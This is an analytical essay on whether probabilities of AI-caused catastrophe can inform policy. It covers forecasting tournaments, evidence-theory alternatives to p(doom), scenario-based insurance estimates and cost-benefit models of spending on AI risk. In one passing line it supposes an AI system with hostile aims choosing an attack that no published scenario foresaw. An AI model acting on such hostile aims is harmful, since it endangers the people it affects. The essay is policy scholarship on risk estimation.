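In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine two people who announce an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Nobody would act on that figure without asking where it came from. Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is sound, and think all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

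Induction means estimating how likely an event is by counting similar past events. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of crashing from the records of comparable drivers, known as a reference class. Using a different set of records might change the estimate by around 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has noted that Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015 could be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. None of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

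Deduction means calculating the probability from a theory. This works for asteroids, with some help from induction. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. AI catastrophe depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and nobody has a comparable theory of either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing a human-level system would need by assuming it needs about as much as a brain. That assumption is much less certain than anything in the asteroid calculation, and it has no bearing on whether people could control the system.

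That leaves subjective probability, a number based on the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call such numbers "feelings dressed up as numbers" and point out that they vary by orders of magnitude. Forecasters who cannot explain a judgement may still ask for trust because their past forecasts were accurate, as good forecasters of elections and wars reasonably do. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that this defence also fails.

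### Can a track record reveal exaggeration?

Suppose two forecasters, F and G, each predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a probability ten thousand times too high. F is the better forecaster, but for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, which scores each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, each would need to make about a trillion.

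The totals depend on G's floor, ε, which is 0.01 here. The two forecasters differ only on events less likely than the floor, which make up a fraction ε of all events. On those events, F's expected advantage is roughly ε under the logarithmic rule and ε² under the Brier score, so averaged over all events it is roughly ε² or ε³. Each score has a variance of about 0.1 due to chance, so an average over N forecasts has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). For F's advantage to be detectable, the standard deviation must be well below ε² or ε³, which requires N to be on the order of 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic rule or 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

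The totals are this large partly because F and G forecast different events, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. Tournaments usually give everyone the same questions, and F and G would then score differently only on rare events. About 100,000 shared questions would be enough to tell them apart, or about 1,000 if the organisers picked only events with true probabilities below 1%. Habitual exaggeration is therefore detectable in principle, but the best-known tournament on existential risk had 172 questions of all kinds, and skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to AI.

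Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. The logarithmic rule imposes an unlimited penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster is safer giving a number at the high end of their range. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and many forecasters belong to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss possible reasons for underestimation, because they place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That may be a fair rule for judging a proposed restriction, but it is a poor basis for concluding that the danger is small, since it means checking for errors in only one direction.

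Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would help under a range of risk estimates, including very low ones, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger. They also think forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effects on employment, can be useful if the question is precise. In 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

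### What the 2022 tournament found

Much of the evidence for both sides comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other subjects took part. They exchanged written arguments over four stages, and the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. This second bonus was a stand-in for rewarding accuracy, because nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for many decades.

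According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert in a forecasting tournament gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts and superforecasters differed most over AI.

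| Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

An official could cite the same study for a 12% chance of catastrophe or a chance of almost zero. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that months of argument did not narrow the gap and that neither side materially moved the other. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that this is because there is so little evidence that could change anyone's mind. That could be true alongside the more ordinary explanations participants have given, including hastily written notes, waits of a week or more for a reply and fading motivation.

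The sample was also unusual. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out, so the expert median comes from people willing to spend months debating catastrophic risks.

The wording of a question can affect estimates even more than the choice of whom to ask. In a companion survey of the public, people who gave the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered with a percentage. The institute's researchers had not expected such a large effect. One of them guessed that it would be weaker among participants who already had considered views and were used to probabilities.

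### How the forecasts have held up

By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that result and three standard tests of language models, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups expected green hydrogen and the capture of carbon dioxide from the air to advance faster than they did, so the forecasters were not simply pessimistic about technology.

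Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters could not beat formulas that predicted no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that pooling forecasts helps, and this result is some evidence against their view, though only for short-term questions.

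Forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their long-term fears, so it could not show whose fears to trust, as the institute had hoped. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor on track records. It also weakens their advice that anyone who must use these numbers should prefer the superforecasters' lower ones. Superforecasters were more surprised by AI's progress than the other group, and their overall record was no better. But underestimating progress does not necessarily mean underestimating the danger, because a person can expect very capable AI and also expect people to control it.

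Newer panels have mostly asked about AI's progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group that the same institute questions repeatedly. Most of the group's forecasts were for much less progress than the heads of AI companies were predicting. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. A published median doesn't show the variation in the panel's answers, about half of which came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

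Another panel used the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes the panel's three rounds in late 2025 and reports that many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with famous colleagues, but it doesn't make up for evidence that the whole panel lacks.

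### Why refusing to give a number does not remove it

Narayanan and Kapoor's critics accept much of this but still want numerical forecasts. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), a Metaculus employee who had previously worked at the institute behind the tournament, mainly argues that everyone who discusses AI policy makes forecasts, and that those who avoid figures use words such as "negligible" or "very unlikely" instead. People understand such words very differently, as the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer found when he asked 23 NATO officers what various phrases meant to them. It is also hard to hold people accountable for vague forecasts.

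Hickman's best example is the war in Ukraine. In the winter of 2021–22 some news outlets published articles saying that Russia would not invade, or probably would not. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Readers could learn more from the changing forecast than from the headlines. But the invasion settled that question within weeks, whereas someone who gives a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 will never have to face the result.

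A person's numerical estimate can still be checked against their other beliefs. Hickman imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, this person would raise their estimate of the extinction risk to one in a thousand. These figures cannot all be right, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk afterwards gives a total risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the starting estimate. The mistake is Hickman's, and anyone can find it with simple arithmetic. They could not do so if the same views were expressed as "negligible" and "somewhat concerning".

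Forecasts can also be tied to nearer-term events. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 questions whose answers should change people's estimates of the risk. A minister could use this method by saying in advance which results would make her reconsider.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own position also relies on unstated estimates. Hickman asks by how much restrictions on AI would increase the danger, and across what range of estimates their preferred policies would still help. Their essay does imply one figure. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%. They remarked that this was about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic, which implies a ceiling for optimism of around 0.015%. The remark was an aside, but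 a government that dismisses the danger makes the same kind of estimate without publishing it.

A reader commented on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. The reader argued that policies should be tested against the possibility that the risk is high as well as the possibility that it is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That is a good argument against banning the training of large models on the basis of a survey median, but it does not justify a minister in telling the public that the risk is low.

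Two of the forecasting researchers who helped to run the tournament had warned beforehand, with a colleague, that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gives three reasons: the stakes are extreme, feedback is slow, and good proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find.

### Belief and Plausibility

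A single probability does not show how much evidence an expert has. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes asking for more than one number. His method comes from evidence theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. If someone asks how likely a star is, you might say 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star. If they ask how strongly the evidence supports a star, the answer is 1/6, because you know of only one star among six faces. If they ask how far a star remains possible, the answer is 4/6, because only two faces are certainly blank. Evidence theory calls the 1/6 Belief, meaning the strength of the evidence for a claim, and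 the 4/6 Plausibility, meaning what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. The gap between them is ignorance, so someone who had seen all six faces would give the same answer to all three questions.

For AI risk, Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. In the die example, these are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is the first plus the third. Lohn calculates a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. Two experts who both say "25%" may hold very different views, because this calculation leaves out how much ignorance each reports.

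| Expert's view | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

The expert in the top row claims to know everything relevant and thinks three-quarters of it counts against catastrophe. The expert in the bottom row knows almost nothing, and that little also counts, on balance, against catastrophe. A government that trusted the first expert would treat AI as a gamble with known odds and decide whether to take it. If it heard from the second expert instead, it would have good reason to fund research before doing anything hard to reverse.

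The bottom row also shows how much the single number depends on the treatment of the unknown part. Lohn's formula ignores the unknown 99.6%, in effect assuming that it resembles the 0.4% the expert does know about. Another common convention splits the unknown part equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, which would give a probability of about 50% for the same view.

Lohn applies the idea to an earlier study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. In principle, the two groups could hold the same Belief. Views of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] produce those two probabilities, and they differ only over the evidence against catastrophe and how much remains unknown. Lohn doubts that the groups' Beliefs really matched, because their written reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for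 catastrophe, but nobody asked them the questions that would have settled it.

#### Combining two experts

Evidence theory also has rules for combining the judgments of independent experts. Suppose expert A finds some evidence for catastrophe and none against it, [0.2, 0, 0.8], while expert B finds no evidence for it and a good deal against it, [0, 0.5, 0.5]. Dempster's rule multiplies each part of A's judgment by each part of B's.

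| | B: no catastrophe, 0.5 | B: unknown, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe, 0.2 | 0.1, conflict | 0.1, catastrophe |
| A: unknown, 0.8 | 0.4, no catastrophe | 0.4, unknown |

The rule discards the 0.1 on which the experts contradict each other and divides the rest by 0.9 so that it adds up to 1. The result is about [0.11, 0.44, 0.44], with a Belief of 0.11 and a Plausibility of 0.56. A variant called Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance instead and gives a similar result, [0.1, 0.4, 0.5].

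Dempster's rule and Yager's rule give very different results when experts strongly disagree. Suppose one expert is 99% certain of catastrophe and another is 99% certain there will be none, each leaving 1% for ignorance. Dempster's rule discards 98% of the combined view as conflict and scales up the rest, giving about 50% for catastrophe, 50% for no catastrophe and only 0.5% for ignorance, even though the experts contradict each other. Yager's rule puts ignorance at 98%, which describes the situation much better. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh made the problem famous with an example of two doctors. One is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, the other is 99% sure of concussion, and each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Under Dempster's rule, the patient certainly has a tumour. Lohn concedes that such paradoxes are an important shortcoming and that no rule suits every case.

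The assumption that experts are independent is an even bigger problem for AI risk. If ten experts each hold the view [0.2, 0, 0.8], both rules raise the combined Belief to 0.89. That makes sense for ten witnesses who saw different things, but not for ten researchers who have all read the same papers. For experts who rely on the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average. He also suggests that analysts can give less weight to experts they consider unreliable. Either choice can change the result a lot, so officials who combine expert views should also publish the individual views.

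Belief and Plausibility are still subjective, and experts have less practice estimating them than estimating probabilities. Plausibility is also easy to misuse on its own. A person who knows nothing about a subject should give almost any claim about it a Plausibility near 1, so a headline figure of "99.7% plausible" for AI catastrophe would mostly reflect ignorance. After asking how likely a catastrophe is, officials should ask separately how strong the evidence is for it and against it. This is the most useful part of the proposal, and it needs no new mathematics.

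### Estimating one scenario at a time

Analysts can also estimate the chance of particular disasters instead of catastrophe in general. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that begins with a specific scenario, such as criminals using AI to attack a company's computers. Analysts estimate how often people attempt the attack, how likely they are to complete every step and how much damage a successful attack would do. They start from historical data, then ask experts how much an AI model would change each figure, given the model's scores on relevant tests. They run the calculation many times with inputs drawn from the experts' ranges to get a range for the expected damage per year.

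This lets critics object more specifically than a p(doom) does, because they can challenge the success rate of a single step. Researchers can also test some steps directly, for instance by measuring whether novices with access to a model can complete a hacking task that novices without it cannot. Another method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which each factor's probability depends on the factors leading into it. It handles connected factors better and is easier to update as evidence arrives. But in its standard form it cannot represent feedback, such as attackers changing tactics after defenders improve, and the number of probabilities it needs grows very quickly as factors are added.

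Nobody can list every way that AI might cause a disaster, so scenario methods give an estimate closer to a minimum than to the whole risk. Officials should mention this limitation whenever they quote a result. Such an estimate is good enough for deciding which defence to pay for first, but it cannot show that a system is safe.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes to shrink this gap by making scenario writing a permanent job, separate from judging the scenarios. An agency would write a detailed story of a disaster, and insurance underwriters would estimate how often such a disaster would happen and what it would cost. The agency would then combine their estimates with data on real events, publish the story with the revised estimate, and begin another story.

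Separating the jobs helps because a vivid story can seem more likely than it is, especially to the person who wrote it. Underwriters with no attachment to the story can give it a very low probability. But an analyst who relies only on past events underestimates the risk. Suppose the imagined disasters would strike once a century on average and cost $50 billion each, for an expected loss of $500 million a year. An analyst who never writes scenarios but happens to think of 30% of that risk would underestimate the expected loss by $350 million a year.

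The proposal has a precedent in American terrorism insurance. The US Treasury has asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive material across part of Atlanta, an attack that has never happened. However, the exercise supports only the plan to estimate losses, because it mainly covers what the attack would cost and not how likely it is. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies to estimating likelihood, since underwriters have no past AI catastrophes to count either.

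The mathematical case for the plan also depends on the underwriters' errors about losses averaging out to zero. If they are all too frightened or too relaxed, adding scenarios will not correct the bias, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that anxious underwriters could push a regulator into an unjustified ban. They also acknowledge that criminals could learn from published scenarios, and that an AI system with hostile aims might choose an attack nobody had written about. Insurance does not work for human extinction, because underwriters price losses in money and nobody would be left to make a claim. The method suits attacks on power grids or outbreaks of disease much better than the permanent loss of human control.

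### What a published estimate should contain

No available method produces a probability of AI catastrophe that every reasonable citizen must accept. A government can still publish its estimate in a way that shows people what the number means and where they could challenge it. The table lists the requirements for doing this and compares them with the most widely quoted figure from the tournament, the AI experts' median of 3%.

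| An estimate should state | The tournament's 3% |
|---|---|
| The event, with a threshold | Human extinction caused by AI. It leaves out disasters with many survivors. |
| The period | By 2100. |
| The policies it assumes | None in particular. Forecasters could assume that governments would act. |
| The question as people saw it | A request for a percentage. Odds might have produced a different answer. |
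| Who answered and who did not | Volunteers. About half of all the tournament's experts dropped out. |
| The spread | The middle half of AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. |
| The basis | Mostly argument and judgement, with little quantitative modelling. |
| The evidence for and against, and what is unknown | One number covers all three. |
| The date, and what would change the estimate | October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. |

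People quoting a figure can easily leave out the threshold, cause or period it refers to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a newer round of the institute's expert panel, which asked separately about a disaster from any source that kills more than 10% of the world's population and about one on that scale directly caused by AI. An answer to the first question is not an estimate of the second. The period matters just as much, because a 3% chance by 2100, spread evenly, is about 0.04% a year, while a 10% chance within five years is about 2% a year, more than fifty times as much.

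A low risk estimate may assume the same policies that it is later used to argue against. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of a large asteroid on course for Earth. If everyone expects engineers to deflect it, the forecast chance of disaster is close to zero, but that would be an absurd reason to cancel the deflection. Similarly, a forecaster may put AI risk at 1% because she expects strict laws. A legislature that cites her estimate as a reason to reject those laws has misread it. Officials should therefore publish two estimates where they can, one with the proposed law and one without it.

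A report should give the exact question in the main text, not in an appendix. The institute had to correct its first report on the expert panel and the post announcing it, *Introducing LEAP*, after a reader noticed that both misdescribed a question about scenarios for AI progress. The question had asked experts to predict other people's judgement, not to say how likely they themselves thought a scenario was.

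An estimate also needs a rule for when to revise it. The experts Jackson and colleagues consulted generally preferred to revise a risk model whenever the evidence changes, rather than only on fixed dates. Examples of such changes are the release of a much more capable AI system and the discovery of a new kind of attack.

A government that considers the danger too small to act on should fill in the same rows, giving a threshold, a period and a range for its estimate. It should also say what evidence it has that a catastrophe will not happen, and not just that it lacks evidence that one will. If it cannot give a range, it should say that it does not know how likely a catastrophe is, and defend its policy as a choice made without that knowledge.

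## Showing the costs, the benefits and the moral premises

A legislature that trusts an estimate of the danger still has to decide how much to give up to reduce it. The usual method is cost-benefit analysis, in which analysts convert a policy's good and bad effects into money and compare the totals. American agencies have done this for major regulations for decades. But the method relies on moral premises that readers cannot identify from the final figure alone.

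### Pricing a small risk

Governments value safety measures by asking what people will pay for a slightly lower risk of death. Suppose each of 10,000 people would give $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one death would be prevented. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life, which is different from what a person would accept in exchange for certain death. Analysts estimate it from surveys or from people's behavior, such as how much they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

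Analysts also use discounting, which shrinks a future cost or benefit by a set percentage for each year of delay. The usual reasons are that money spent now could have earned a return elsewhere and that people prefer to have good things sooner. Over long periods, the choice of percentage can greatly change the result. The White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024) gives the example of health benefits worth $4,500 that arrive in 40 years. They are worth about $300 today at 7% a year and about $2,000 at 2%.

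### The break-even calculation

Given a value for a statistical life, anyone can work out the break-even risk reduction, which is how much a policy must reduce the danger to be worth its cost. The illustration below uses round numbers for the United States and counts only people alive now.

- Value at stake: 340 million people × $10 million each = $3.4 quadrillion.
- Cost of the policy: $1 billion a year.
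- Break-even risk reduction: $1 billion ÷ $3.4 quadrillion ≈ 3 in 10 million a year.

The policy costs each American about $3 a year, which is what a person with ordinary attitudes to risk would pay to lower their yearly chance of death by about 3 in 10 million. The policy is therefore worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of everyone dying by that much.

Supporters of a policy may find this very persuasive, because 3 in 10 million sounds tiny. But nobody can measure an effect that small. A policy that achieved it would prevent one catastrophe every 3.4 million years on average, so no record of results could show whether it worked. People also couldn't detect a policy that made things worse by the same amount, for instance by driving developers to a country with weaker rules.

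The answer also depends on the initial size of the risk. If the yearly risk is 0.04%, roughly what a 3% chance by 2100 implies, removing less than a thousandth of it would be enough to justify the policy. If the yearly risk is one in a million, the policy must remove nearly a third of it. At one in 10 million, the policy would not be worth $1 billion even if it removed all of the risk.

Officials should therefore publish the break-even figure together with a statement of whether they expect the policy to reach it. For the publication law, they would state how much they expect the law to reduce the risk, how it would do so, and who made the estimate. They could also name an observable effect, such as developers doing more safety testing, and explain how much of the assumed benefit depends on it. An opponent who says the law will achieve nothing should have to explain why the true effect is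 below the break-even figure.

### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should spend far more on preventing disasters even if future generations do not matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the risk over the next hundred years, they use Toby Ord's estimates of 10% from AI, 5% from nuclear war and 3% from engineered pandemics. These combine to about 17%, or 1.85% a decade if spread evenly. An American's chance of dying in such an event in the next ten years would then be about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

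In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley list measures that the US government could fund, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new germs, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

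| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Fall in the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade | 0.1 points |
| Fall in each American's risk of death (at least 5 in 9 people die) | 0.055 points |
| American lives saved on average, out of 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value if the benefit arrives after ten years, discounted at 7% | $646 billion |
| Cost, all paid at the start | $400 billion |

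These inputs are deliberately cautious. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share alone, about $517 billion, exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley think cutting the risk by 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, the Transportation Department's value of $11.8 million per statistical life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits come to about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. That total leaves out the value of preventing smaller disasters and deaths in other countries.

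The weak point is the estimated cut in risk. To defend a cut of 0.1 percentage points, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that match the evidence about ours, and say it is plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. That makes the claim clearer but doesn't supply evidence for it. On their cautious inputs, the package breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 points, so if they have overestimated the cut even modestly, the costs could exceed the benefits. Someone who puts the decade's total risk below 0.06% would reject the package outright, because it cannot remove more risk than exists.

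Shulman and Thornley also treat Ord's 10% for AI as the chance that at least 5 billion people die. Ord was estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe, which could include a future in which people survive under the permanent control of machines. Some of the catastrophes they count might therefore kill far fewer people than they assume.

AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of the package's itemised costs, which total about $320 billion. Most of the rest is for pandemics, where the argument is much stronger. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. That calculation relies on how often bad pandemics have happened, and there is no similar record for AI. A minister who cites the package as proof that AI spending pays is therefore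 relying on evidence about pandemic measures such as vaccines and wastewater monitoring. On the same cautious inputs, $10 billion for AI alone would break even if it cut the risk over the decade by about 1.5 in 100,000. That may well be achievable, but it needs to be justified separately. The calculation also covers spending, mostly on research and monitoring, so it is little help in judging a licensing law or a pause, whose main drawback would be delays to new products and discoveries.

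### Why longtermism asks for too much

The better-known argument for preventing extinction appeals to the people who might live later. Shulman and Thornley object that it would justify more than its supporters want. If each of the ten trillion future lives described earlier counted for $10 million without discounting, then a policy that cut the risk of extinction by 3 in 10 million, a change nobody could detect, would be worth almost $30 trillion, or about a year's output of the American economy.

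Shulman and Thornley describe what a government might do if it took this premise seriously. It could pay scientists large salaries to stay away from risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents live permanently cut off from everyone else and train to restart civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. They conclude that no democratic government could adopt and keep such a policy, since most citizens care only to a limited degree about whether future generations exist.

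Asking whether voters would put up with a policy is a weaker test than public justification. But a policy that fails this test is very unlikely to pass the stricter one, so a government should not present longtermism as a premise that its citizens already share.

Shulman and Thornley also claim that giving up the longtermist policy sacrifices little, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already fund most of the best measures, and extra ones would add less and less. In their example, an engineered germ has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. A measure that halves the first chance removes half a percentage point of risk. A second measure that halves the other chance removes only a quarter of a point more. This argument is convincing where cheap measures can remove most of the risk.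 It is less convincing for AI, because some people think only slowing the technology down would help much, and that is expensive. If they are right, the longtermist and cost-benefit policies would differ a lot.

#### What citizens would pay for the future

Citizens may still want to spend something on people who do not yet exist. Shulman and Thornley would count this as altruistic willingness to pay, meaning what people would give to uphold their moral commitments. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 each a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects that mainly help the far future, such as refuges where a small group could survive a disaster and rebuild. One precedent is the US Department of Justice's analysis of rules on access to public buildings, which considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make those buildings accessible to people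 who do.

One objection is that people who care about others also care about the costs those others bear, so counting only the benefits would lead everyone to pay too much. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations will not be paying for the refuges. Another objection is that charities should handle moral causes. They answer that many people will contribute only if they know others are contributing too, which a government can ensure.

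Finding the right amount is harder. The $5 is an illustration, not a survey result. Related surveys suggest that answers would depend on how the question is asked. In one, 23% of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, but 50% did when asked to consider the long-term consequences. A government could get a higher figure just by adding a paragraph to the questionnaire. It would also have to count opposing moral commitments, such as a wish to see AI cure diseases sooner.

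Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to accept the resulting budget as a limit, in private as well as in public. In their view, longtermists may try to persuade citizens to care more about the future, but should not press governments to spend more than citizens would support. Shulman and Thornley also warn longtermists against counting future lives in the benefits and then comparing the total with spending limits designed for present lives. Officials should watch for this mismatch, because the resulting calculation looks like ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

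### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Stanford economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion with much larger sums in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He begins with COVID-19. The United States lost about 4% of its yearly output (GDP) while limiting a disease that killed around 0.3% of the people it threatened, and many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones admits the comparison has limits and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount to spend on the pandemic.

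The model imagines a typical person who divides each year's income between ordinary consumption and reducing AI risk. A single danger arrives at the end of ten years. Spending lowers it, with diminishing effect, towards a floor that no amount of money can remove. With the baseline figures, the remaining risk is

1% × [0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5ⁿ]

where n is the total spent, measured in years of GDP. The initial risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and one full year's GDP removes half of that half. The person is selfish and gives no weight to future generations.

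Under these assumptions, the best choice in the March 2025 draft is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is halved, or to 7.2% if spending a year's GDP would remove only 20% of the removable risk. It rises to 29.5% if the calculation also counts future people equal in number to the present population. Because most of the inputs are guesses, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values.

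| Simulations | Average share of GDP | Runs in which the best choice is to spend nothing | Runs that justify at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial risk between 0% and 2% | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Same, counting one future generation | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Initial risk between 0% and 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

The runs with no spending are those in which the danger is small and money does little to reduce it.

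These results are hard to reconcile with the $100,000 that Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The cause appears to be that the equations count ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year of spending as the cost. If both cover the same period, the first dollar spent in the baseline case buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best choice is to spend nothing. The simulations use the same equations, so their averages are also too high.

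The correction doesn't show that governments should ignore the danger. If the initial risk were 5% and everything else stayed the same, the first dollar spent would buy about $2 of safety. A few cheap measures might also reduce the risk far more than a smooth curve allows, and nobody knows what fraction of the risk spending a year's GDP would remove. But Jones presents heavy spending as the right choice in most scenarios, and after the correction it is justified only if the risk is fairly high or the measures are unusually effective. Anyone can check this because the paper lists every input and equation, which few government statements about AI risk do.

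### Moral choices inside the numbers

#### From small risks to everyone's death

The value of a statistical life is estimated from the modest sums people pay for small changes in their own safety. The break-even illustration stays within that range, since the cost is $3 a person. Its intermediate figure of $3.4 quadrillion is more than a hundred times America's yearly output, and nobody could pay it. Large changes in risk are different because people run out of money. Jones assumes in the opening arithmetic that someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1-in-100 chance, but that person might not have $100,000.

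Multiplying $10 million by the population treats the death of everyone as 340 million separate deaths. Many people would think it worse than that, because their children and everything they had worked for would be lost too. Shulman and Thornley suggest a higher value for deaths in a catastrophe, as British and American officials have recommended for deaths from cancer. Other people may think everyone's death is no worse than the same number of separate deaths, and data on miners' wages cannot show which view is right.

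#### Very small probabilities

When the stakes are large enough, a tiny probability can dominate the analysis. If ten trillion future lives are valued at $10 million each, a $1 billion policy breaks even by lowering the risk of extinction by one in 100 billion. Supporters of almost any proposal can claim a reduction that large. Supporters of the opposite proposal can claim it too, because faster AI progress might help to prevent a pandemic, and nobody can show that the chance of this is smaller than one in 100 billion.

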